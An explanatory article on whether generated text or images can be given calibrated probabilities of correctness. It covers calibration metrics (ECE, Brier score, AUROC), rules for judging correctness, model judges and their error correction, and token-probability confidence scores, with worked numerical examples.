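# Can a generated text or image be given a calibrated probability of being correct?

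## What a calibrated probability is

A forecaster is calibrated when, at every probability level, events happen about as often as forecast. For example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast and on about 80 percent of the days with an 80 percent forecast. Machine-learning researchers later applied the idea to classifiers, programs that sort inputs under a fixed set of labels. Anyone with a list of the right labels can check whether about 80 percent of the inputs that a classifier labels "cat" with 80 percent probability are cats.

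The check is harder for generative models. A language model that writes a page, or an image model that draws a scene, produces one of an enormous number of possible outputs, many of them acceptable and many partly right, and there is no list of labels to compare it with. To judge whether a probability like "80 percent likely to be correct" can be calibrated for such an output, it helps to know how models generate outputs and how statisticians test probabilities.

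### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the step with the longer text. Because the draws are random, the same question can get a different answer on a second try.

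Operators usually adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, written $\tau$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

A temperature of $\tau = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely, with "all" at 0.27. Changing the temperature doesn't change what the network has learned or the facts of the world. Because a token's probability depends in part on this setting, there is reason not to read it as the token's chance of being right.

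Calibration also depends on how a model was trained. A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers then usually train it further, on instructions paired with good responses and on pairs of responses where people preferred one, or on tasks with checkable results. This produces a post-trained model, and the familiar chat assistants are all post-trained. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training makes their calibration worse, even where it improves accuracy. A calibration result for one kind of model therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

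### The weather forecaster and the classifier

The standard formulation of calibration comes from the statistician A. P. Dawid. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) considers a long run of rain forecasts. For each value $\omega$, $p$ is the proportion of days on which it rained, among those with a forecast probability close to $\omega$. Plotting $p$ against $\omega$ gives the forecaster's calibration curve, and the forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal, $p = \omega$.

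This definition does not require a "true" probability of rain for a particular Tuesday. One could try to define that probability by collecting days identical to that Tuesday in all relevant respects, but Dawid doubted that anyone could do this in practice, or that two forecasters would agree on which days to include. Calibration avoids this difficulty by comparing forecasts with outcomes over a group of days. A calibrated 30 percent therefore describes many days together, and the weather on a single day can neither confirm nor refute it.

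For a classifier the definition is nearly the same, with "the predicted label is right" in the place of "it rained". Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration can part company. On one set of images, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network got more images right but had an average confidence well above its accuracy.

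A medical case shows what such a probability is good for. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe a system that reads a scan of a patient's eye and gives a probability of retinal disease. If the system is calibrated, half of the retinas with a 50 percent score are diseased, and eight in ten of those with an 80 percent score. A doctor would probably order different tests for a patient at 30 percent than for a patient at 0.1 percent, although the most likely label for both is "healthy". (At 30 percent, the label "healthy" has a 70 percent chance of being correct.)

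The eye scan is easy to test because the possible answers are fixed in advance and a later diagnosis settles which was right. Even when everyone agrees on what the labels are, though, they may not cover every case. Rudner and Toner mention a classifier that reads handwritten digits in zip codes. Its ten scores must sum to one, so it can't assign a probability to "none of the above" when there is a squashed bug on the page.

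### Free-form output

Rudner and Toner use the question "What is the capital of France?" to show what changes when a model's output is language. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct, but each is a different string of tokens. Suppose a model produces them with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15. The most likely string has a probability of one half, although 95 percent of the model's answers would be right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note an exception. In a multiple-choice test, a single token (A, B, C or D) is the whole answer, so its probability can serve as a classifier's confidence. In other formats, it is unclear how to get from token probabilities to confidence in what the answer means.

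*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) treats a generative model as a learned probability distribution that can be sampled, and a classifier as the special case where the possible outputs are labels. Let $\hat{p}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model produces output $y$ when its input is $x$, and let $\hat{q}$, in Dobriban's notation, be the probability that the answer is right. For a classifier, $\hat{p}$ is at least a natural candidate for $\hat{q}$, but for a paragraph it is useless as an estimate, because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. A paragraph of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a joint probability below one in a billion, even if every word is correct.

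So $\hat{q}$ has to come from somewhere else. Researchers start from a confidence score, which is any number that should be higher for outputs more likely to be correct, whether or not it behaves like a probability. To test the score, they also need a label for each output, correct or incorrect. How to label a long text or a picture is a separate question, but once the labels exist, the arithmetic is the same for a paragraph as for an eye scan.

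### Four ways to test the numbers

One small example can illustrate all the standard measures. Suppose a model produces twenty outputs. It gives ten of them a confidence of 0.9, and seven of those are correct. It gives the other ten a confidence of 0.6, and six of those are correct. Its overall accuracy is thirteen out of twenty, or 0.65.

A **reliability diagram** is Dawid's calibration curve for a finite set of outputs. It groups the outputs into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, one point lies on the diagonal (confidence 0.6, accuracy 0.6) and the other lies well below it (confidence 0.9, accuracy 0.7). The diagram does not show how many outputs are in each bin, as Guo and colleagues note.

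**Expected calibration error** (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th of $M$ bins and $n$ is the number of outputs. In the example the ECE is $\tfrac{10}{20}|0.7 - 0.9| + \tfrac{10}{20}|0.6 - 0.6| = 0.10$.

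Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE estimates are biased and depend on a choice of bins that authors rarely justify. Suppose eight of the 0.6 outputs in the example had been correct instead of six. Two bins would give an ECE of 0.20, but a single bin over all twenty outputs would give zero, because overconfidence in one half would cancel underconfidence in the other. Bins with few outputs can instead make the ECE too high. A source of outputs that is right 90 percent of the time will still get seven or fewer right in about 7 percent of batches of ten, and because the formula takes absolute values, such chance deviations can only raise the ECE. Ten outputs are therefore too few to show that a model is overconfident.

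The **Brier score** does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Each correct output at 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 and each incorrect one has 0.81, so the first ten add up to 2.5. At 0.6 the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, and the second ten add up to 2.4. The Brier score is the mean over all twenty, $4.9/20 = 0.245$, and a lower score is better.

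Squaring the difference may look arbitrary, but it makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*, that is, a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability he or she actually believes. Suppose the real chance of success is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$. The expected cost is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. With the plain absolute difference in place of the square, the expected cost would be $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$. For any $q$ above one half this keeps falling as $p$ rises, so a forecaster who believed 70 percent would do best to announce 100. That rule is improper, and anyone who trained or selected models by it would be asking for overconfidence.

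The last measure, **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), ignores the values of the confidence scores and looks only at their order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half:

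$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-}),$$

where $s^+$ is the score of a random correct output and $s^-$ that of a random incorrect one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is a coin flip.

The example has 13 correct and 7 incorrect outputs, which makes 91 pairs of one correct and one incorrect output. The correct output has the higher score in 28 pairs (seven correct at 0.9 against four incorrect at 0.6), the lower score in 18, and the same score in 45. Counting each tie as half a win, AUROC is $(28 + 22.5)/91$, or about 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The treatment of ties matters a lot when a model uses only a few round numbers. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only strict wins and would give 0.31 here, wrongly suggesting that incorrect outputs tend to get higher scores.

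### The constant forecaster

A forecaster who knows only that 65 percent of such outputs are correct could assign 0.65 to all twenty without looking at them. All the forecasts fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score is $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$, better than the model's 0.245. The AUROC is 0.5 because correct and incorrect outputs all receive the same probability. The table compares this forecaster with the model and two other cases.

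| Confidence on the same twenty outputs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| Constant forecaster: 0.65 throughout | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| The model with 0.9 corrected to 0.7 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 0.51 on each correct output, 0.49 on each incorrect one | 0.49 | 0.240 | 1.00 |

Dawid remarked that a constant forecaster, who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain, is calibrated, but that this does not make the forecasts good. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point about ECE and contrast it with the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. The contrast is fair, but a proper rule gives little protection here, because the constant forecaster in the table also beats the model on the Brier score. Always quoting the overall accuracy gives a score of 0.2275. The model scores 0.245, because its miscalibration adds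 0.02, eight times the 0.0025 it gains back by telling better outputs from worse ones.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, call the criterion weak and easily met. They give the example of weather that alternates daily between rain and sunshine forever. A forecast of a 50 percent chance of rain every day is calibrated, but forecasting 10 percent before each dry day and 90 percent before each wet one is not, since rain never falls on the 10 percent days. Yet the second set of forecasts is far more informative, and its Brier score is 0.01, against 0.25 for the constant forecast (lower is better). Foster and Vohra also prove that a randomized rule using only past forecasts and outcomes can come arbitrarily close to calibration on any sequence of weather, so a forecaster who knows no meteorology could meet the criterion.

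Calibration alone is easy to achieve. It is necessary, because without it the number cannot be taken at face value, but a useful probability must also separate good outputs from bad. The forecaster in the last row of the table is very badly calibrated but ranks the outputs perfectly, and anyone who has seen enough labelled outputs can repair it by reading 0.51 as "correct" and 0.49 as "incorrect". Relabelling cannot repair the constant forecast of 0.65, which gives a reader no help in deciding which of twenty outputs to check by hand. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore seem too harsh in considering ranking the less useful property in deployment, on the ground that AUROC does not show whether the numbers themselves are meaningful.

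### What a probability of correctness needs

Giving a generated output a probability of being correct requires a correctness rule, a confidence score, a fit to observed errors and a reference class. The correctness rule consists of a stated test for whether an output is correct and a human or machine judge to apply it. The confidence score must tend to rank correct outputs above incorrect ones, or the result can be no better than the constant forecaster. The fit turns the score into a probability. In the third row of the table, for example, outputs scored 0.9 were correct seven times in ten, so the fit changed 0.9 to 0.7.

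The reference class is the group of outputs over which the probability is meant to match the observed frequency, and it is the easiest of the four to leave unstated. In Foster and Vohra's example, it rains every even day and never on odd days. A constant forecast of 50 percent matches the frequency of rain over all days, but it is 50 points too high on odd days and 50 points too low on even days.

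## What it means for a text to be correct

A probability is the probability of an event. For a rain forecast the event is fairly clear, but for a text someone has to define it by writing a correctness rule, choosing a judge to apply the rule, and recording the judge's verdict as a label. Changing the rule or the judge changes the event, and a probability calibrated for one event can be badly miscalibrated for another.

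*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical rule for short answers. Human raters saw a question, a reference answer and a proposed answer, and marked whether the two answers were equivalent. Different wording and extra detail were acceptable, but a contradiction or a missing essential fact was not. Raters had to ignore their own knowledge of the subject. "Correct" here means "agrees with the reference", so a true answer counts as wrong when the reference is out of date. The rule in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) has a third grade, "not attempted". Evaluators who use it must decide whether to drop such answers or count them as errors, and the choice changes the accuracy that the confidence has to match.

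In *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) treat the judge's reading of a text as a separate random step, after prompt wording and text generation. They ask analysts to state which steps they hold fixed and which property of the text they care about. They add that the choice of judge is also partly random, since it often depends on practical considerations.

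### One answer, many wordings

The easiest case is a question with a single right answer that can be phrased in many ways. Researchers long tested such answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. Recall is the length of this series divided by the length of the reference, precision is its length divided by the length of the answer being tested, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. An answer counts as correct if its F1 score reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

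Suppose the reference is "Edinburgh" and a model writes "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh". Word recall is 1, precision is 1/6 and F1 is 0.29, so the correct answer fails. If the reference is the full sentence instead, the wrong answer "The capital of Scotland is Glasgow" shares five of its six words with the reference and passes with an F1 of 0.83.

A second language model, prompted to compare meanings, does much better. Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

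$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate expected by chance. Pairs of human raters reached 0.83 to 0.86, and the model judge reached 0.80 to 0.85 with individual raters. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5 scored zero. The models had been told to answer in full sentences, and under that threshold nearly all answers received the same label.

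### Several right answers

Some questions have more than one right answer, and a reference may list only a few of them. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that references also miss correct answers that are less specific or that cover only part of a long list. The rule for judging correctness must therefore specify whether "the 1960s" counts as correct when the reference is "1964", and whether one name is enough when the full answer has twelve.

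*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that correct answers looked more uncertain when a question had several right answers, which made them harder to tell from incorrect ones. A model that spreads its probability over five correct answers can appear as uncertain as one that is guessing.

Each reading of an ambiguous question has its own right answer. *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about a car's average fuel economy that doesn't specify city or highway driving. Another example is a question about an SUV's cargo space, which depends on whether the rear seats are up or down.

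Suppose 60 percent of the people who ask about fuel economy mean highway driving, and a model always gives the right highway figure. If the rule accepts a right answer to any reasonable reading, the model is correct every time. If the rule requires an answer to the reading the user had in mind, the model is correct 60 percent of the time. If the rule requires both figures or a question back to the user, which Prabhudesai and colleagues consider the ideal response, the model is never correct. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that models often settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and then look more certain than they do on questions they get wrong. The paper calls this overconfidence, which is right under the second and third rules, but high confidence may be justified under the first.

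### Partly right texts

A page with nineteen true statements and one false one is only partly correct. An evaluator can reject any text that contains an error, accept texts above some standard, label each claim separately, or give partial credit. With partial credit, a single confidence number becomes ambiguous. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* that "70 percent" could mean a 70 percent chance that the answer is entirely correct, or certainty that it is 70 percent correct.

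Huang and colleagues replace both the label and the confidence with distributions over a range of scores, for instance the grades 0 to 5 rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each answer $A_i$ and score $s$, $T_i(s)$ is the probability that a grader gives the answer that score, which allows for graders who disagree. $C_i(s)$ is the model's confidence that the answer deserves the score. They compare the two distributions with three metrics.

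The first, ECE-M, computes a calibration error for every score level and weights it by how often the level occurs:

$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_{s} \Pr(Y = s)\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\Pr(Y = s \mid C(s)) - C(s)\bigr|,$$

where $Y$ is the score that the answer receives. The second is the correlation, across answers, between the expected score according to the model, $\sum_s s\,C_i(s)$, and the expected score according to the grader, $\sum_s s\,T_i(s)$. It measures how well the model sorts better answers from worse ones.

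The third, selective F1, measures how well the confidence picks out good answers. An answer is good if its expected score from the grader reaches a quality threshold $\tau_s$. The metric selects an answer if the model's confidence that it will score at least $\tau_s$ reaches a confidence threshold $\tau_c$. Precision $P$ is the share of selected answers that are good, recall $R$ is the share of good answers that are selected, and selective F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$.

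The gain over a single number is real. Compare an answer that is certainly 60 percent right with one that has a 60 percent chance of being entirely right and a 40 percent chance of being worthless. Both have an expected score of 0.6, but someone who wants a starting point for further work may prefer the first, and someone who needs a complete answer can only use the second. The distributions keep these cases apart. (The correlation metric merges them again, because it uses only expected scores.)

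ECE-M ignores the distance between levels, so a model that is sure of a score of 0.8 gets the same penalty whether the true score is 0.6 or 0. It can also make a useless forecast look good. On ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers, a baseline that put nearly all its confidence on the score 0 had an ECE-M of 28.2 percent, slightly better than the 29.0 percent for a method in which the model graded its own answer several times. Yet the baseline's correlation was close to zero and its selective F1 was zero. If true scores are spread evenly over six levels, a confidence of zero in any one level is off by only one sixth, and always predicting 0 gives an ECE-M of 28 percent.

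Finer grades are also less reliable. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model judge matched the label of a panel of five experts exactly in 92 percent of cases when judging validity, but in only 67 percent on a five-level score. Counting near misses as partial agreement closes most of that gap. In *AuthTrace* (2026), which uses a scale from 0 to 3, most disagreements were between the two middle grades. Six levels also require estimating six calibration curves from the same number of labelled texts.

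For most purposes, a yes-or-no event with a stated standard, such as "a grader would give this at least 0.8", seems a better choice than a full distribution over grades because it is easier to label and check. Anyone who has the distribution can get the event's probability by adding up the probabilities of all grades from 0.8 upwards, but can't recover the distribution from that probability alone. The distribution is therefore worth the extra work when different readers need different standards.

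### True sentences that mislead

A summary of a drug trial might truthfully report that most patients improved but leave out that patients on the placebo improved just as much. A judge who checks the summary sentence by sentence will find no error. The summary counts as incorrect only if the rule applies to the text as a whole and forbids omissions that would change the reader's conclusion.

Santilli and colleagues' rule covers omissions, but only of facts in the reference. Without a reference, the judge has to know what is missing, and people differ on what is essential. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people judged whether 30 model answers distorted history, and their chance-corrected agreement was a moderate 0.56. The majority vote of the model judges matched the human majority in 86 percent of cases, which the paper cites as support for using model judges. But a majority label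 doesn't show whether the raters were unanimous or split three to two, and a model that assigns 60 percent probability to the majority label in a three-to-two case may be describing the raters quite well.

Exaggeration raises the same difficulty. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three model judges' decisions about whether sources supported a claim with those of two annotators. The judges agreed with one annotator on 90 to 95 percent of claims and with the other on 80 to 90 percent. One judge, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that the second annotator considered supported, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

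### Poems and opinions

A poem has no reference answer, and neither does an opinion on whether a city should build a stadium. For such texts, the only event to predict is that certain raters would approve of the text, and their approval can be observed. For example, Chatbot Arena is a website where users see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these votes as the true labels when they estimate how often one model beats others.

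A probability of approval depends on the raters as much as on the text, so anyone reporting it must say who the raters are. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay people rated emotionally supportive replies on three qualities. Agreement between experts was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40. Agreement between the average lay rating and the average expert rating was 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, so lay approval predicted expert approval only weakly on the first two qualities. Expertise also matters for factual work. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that a model judged long research answers more like people with some expertise in the topic than like people with deep expertise.

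The rule must also specify whether one rater or a majority decides if a text is correct. If 70 percent of readers like a poem, the probability that a random reader likes it is 0.7, but the probability that most of a large panel likes it is close to 1.

### How well model judges agree with people

People are too slow and expensive to label every output, so most labels in calibration research now come from model judges. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison of model judges with people, tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers, each of which three people had scored 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference. Agreement between two people averaged a kappa of 0.80. Half of the judges came close to or slightly exceeded that figure, and the highest reached 0.81.

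Smaller checks had similar results. In *RouterWorld* (2026), a judge matched the majority of six annotators on 92 percent of 150 mostly objective tasks. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator checked 492 summary sentences against their source documents. The best judge disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the weakest on up to 29 percent.

An agreement rate does not show whether a judge tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88 percent agreement between a model judge and human raters on legal answers. The judge rejected 10.8 percent of all answers although the raters considered them correct, and accepted only 0.9 percent that the raters considered wrong. As a result, it marked 62 percent of the answers correct, compared with 72 percent for the raters. By contrast, 60 to 65 percent of the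 errors made by the best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026) came from accepting a wrong answer.

Some apparent judge errors occur because the judges were given a different rule from the one used to label the answers. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the labels recorded whether an answer repeated a particular planted falsehood, but the judges had to flag any factual error. When people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms, they found none that was clearly a false alarm. Twenty-two of the answers contained some other error, two had been mislabeled, and one case was unclear.

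### When the judge and the score share a bias

Labeling errors can also make the wrong confidence score look best. Santilli and colleagues tested this by keeping the answers and scores fixed and changing only the correctness function, the automatic test that labels each answer as correct or incorrect. They used four question-answering datasets, four models of about 7 billion parameters, eight confidence scores and seven correctness functions, some with several thresholds. For each combination, they used AUROC to measure how well the confidence score ranked answers labeled correct above those labeled incorrect.

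The ranking of the scores depended on the correctness function. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive with real confidence scores when word-overlap functions measured correctness, but came last when models judged it.

The cause was answer length. One of the confidence scores was the total probability of the answer, which falls with every added token, and its rank correlation with length was about 0.9 in magnitude. ROUGE-L's F1 score also falls as answers get longer, as in the Edinburgh example, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 in magnitude. The prompted model judge's correlation with length was about zero.

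An example with four answers shows the effect. Two are correct and two are incorrect, and each pair has one short answer and one long one. The confidence score depends only on length and is higher for short answers, so its true AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. If the correctness function wrongly rejects the long correct answer, only the short correct answer is still labeled correct. It scores higher than both long answers and ties with the short incorrect one, so the measured AUROC is 2.5/3, or about 0.83.

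Errors unrelated to the confidence score do less damage. Santilli and colleagues prove that they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the expected order of the scores intact, provided the labels are better than chance. For random label flips with probability $p$, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give the formula

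$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1 - 2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p,$$

which holds when correct and incorrect answers are equally common. With a tenth of the labels flipped, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also measured how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing a favourable correctness function. A score based on the least likely token in the answer ranked among the top three methods on 12.5 percent of their datasets when they averaged over several model judges, and on 50 percent when they used the most favourable function. They recommend computing the result separately for each of several judges and averaging the results, and report that using four judges roughly halves the spread of the estimate.

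Santilli and colleagues recommend using models as judges. Their evidence is strong for short factual answers, but they did not test essays or summaries. They also warn that if the same model serves as judge and as part of the confidence score, its errors may affect both the judgments and the scores and inflate the result.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

A judge whose errors are unrelated to the confidence score may be good enough for ranking, but not for calibration, because even purely random errors change the frequency that the stated probability has to match.

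Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of incorrect ones. In a group where half the answers are correct, it accepts $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.625$, so the group appears to be 62.5 percent correct. The size of the distortion depends on the true rate:

| Truly correct | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% |
| 30% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 75.5% |
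| 90% | 88.5% |

A model that gave these five groups confidences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated. If the groups were equally large, its expected calibration error measured against the judge's labels would still be 0.13, and adjusting its confidences to fit those labels would make them worse. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that neither more data nor a majority vote of several judges generally removes this bias.

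The true rate can be recovered if the judge's error rates are known. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (its sensitivity), $q_0$ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects (its specificity) and $\hat{p}$ the share of all answers that it accepts. The estimated true rate is then

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, the formula gives $(0.625 + 0.70 - 1)/(0.70 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.325/0.65 = 0.5$, the correct value. Lee and colleagues take the formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Hanada and Futami apply the same correction inside each confidence bin to get a corrected calibration error.

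The formula is unreliable when the judge is little better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in the numerator are greatly magnified. The formula also requires enough human labels to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$. By the variance formula of Lee and colleagues, with 100 human-labelled correct answers and 100 incorrect ones, the corrected estimate of 50 percent would have a range of about 42 to 58 percent, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. With very few labels, the corrected rate can be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

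The most serious failure occurs when error rates differ between groups. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, using judges that graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. For one judge, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates could make the more accurate model appear clearly worse.

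The same can happen between confidence levels, since Hanada and Futami's correction assumes that the judge's error rates don't depend on the confidence score. Suppose confident errors are more persuasive, and the judge accepts 60 percent of the incorrect answers in the high-confidence group instead of 30 percent. If 80 percent of that group is correct, the judge accepts 88 percent, and the formula with the old error rates gives an estimate of 89 percent correct.

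The remedy is to have people label a sample from each confidence group and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each group. This takes many more human labels, and it may be better to use those labels directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and the corrected estimate had no lower variance for any of them than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected estimate did have lower variance.

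## Probabilities the model gives to its words

A calibrated probability requires a confidence score as well as labels. Token probabilities can serve as that score with the least extra computation, because a language model already computes them as it writes.

### From one token to a whole text

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the response. The probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens already written:

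$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \hat{p}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Because of the chain rule of probability, the same model can either predict the next word of text that people write or generate new text, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful because people often write such sentences, but a program that makes up such a sentence about a named person will almost always write something false.

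The product is therefore the probability that the model writes the text. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.50, "It's Paris" with 0.25, "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.15 and "Lyon" with 0.10. Grouping the answers by meaning gives Paris 0.90, but this is still only the probability that the model will name Paris. A model could also give "Sydney" a probability of 0.90 as the capital of Australia, and nine in ten of its answers to that question would then be wrong. Measuring how often answers with a probability of 0.90 are right requires many questions whose answers have been labelled right or wrong.

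A second problem is that a text's probability falls as it gets longer. A text of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.98, has a probability of $0.98^{200}$, or about 0.018, which is the chance of getting exactly the same 200 tokens on a second run. A ten-token answer with only 0.90 per token has a probability of 0.35, about twenty times higher, although each of its tokens is less probable.

### The usual repairs

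Several scores are meant to correct for length or to find the tokens that matter. The table shows four of them for two 200-token texts. In text A, every token has probability 0.98. In text B, 199 tokens have probability 0.99 and one, say a year of birth, has 0.05.

| Score | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| Mean token probability | 0.980 | 0.985 |
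| Minimum token probability | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $\hat{p}(y \mid x)^{1/T}$. Both it and the ordinary mean treat every token as equally informative about correctness. In text B the 199 easy tokens outweigh the doubtful year, and the ordinary mean even ranks B above A. The minimum is the probability of the doubtful year, but using it assumes that any error would be at the least likely token. In many texts that token is an unusual adjective or the first word of a sentence. The minimum also tends to fall as a text gets longer, since there are more chances for an unlikely token.

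Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary at a given step:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \hat{p}(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \log \hat{p}(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The average of $H_t$ over the text can serve as an uncertainty score if a wide spread of probabilities reflects doubt about the facts. The spread can also come from a choice between synonyms. A step with equal probabilities for "begins", "starts" and "opens" has an entropy of $\log 3 = 1.10$, higher than the $\log 2 = 0.69$ of a step split evenly between two birth years, although the choice of verb doesn't affect whether the text is correct.

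Another fix is to score only the tokens that carry facts, such as names, dates and quantities. This requires a reliable way to find those tokens, and it assumes that the model gives them lower probabilities when it is unsure of the fact. That assumption may fail because each probability depends on the words already written. For example, once a model has placed a scientist at the wrong university, it can give that university's city a probability close to 1.

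### Scores that allow for several good outputs

All these scores are computed from only the one text that the model produced. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, argue that this lowers the scores on tasks with many valid outputs, such as translation, because the model must divide its probability among several good answers. They use beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at every step, to produce the 100 most probable outputs for each input. They compute two scores from these outputs.

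The first is the ratio of the top output's probability to that of the $k$-th output, with $k$ chosen on separate data. It is high when the best output stands well above an average one. The second, tail thinness, is the sum of the squared probabilities after rescaling them to add up to one:

$$\text{Tail thinness} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2$$

The score is 1 if one output has all the probability and $1/N$ if all $N$ outputs are equally likely. If four equally good outputs split all the probability evenly, the score is 0.25, far above the 0.01 for 100 equally likely outputs.

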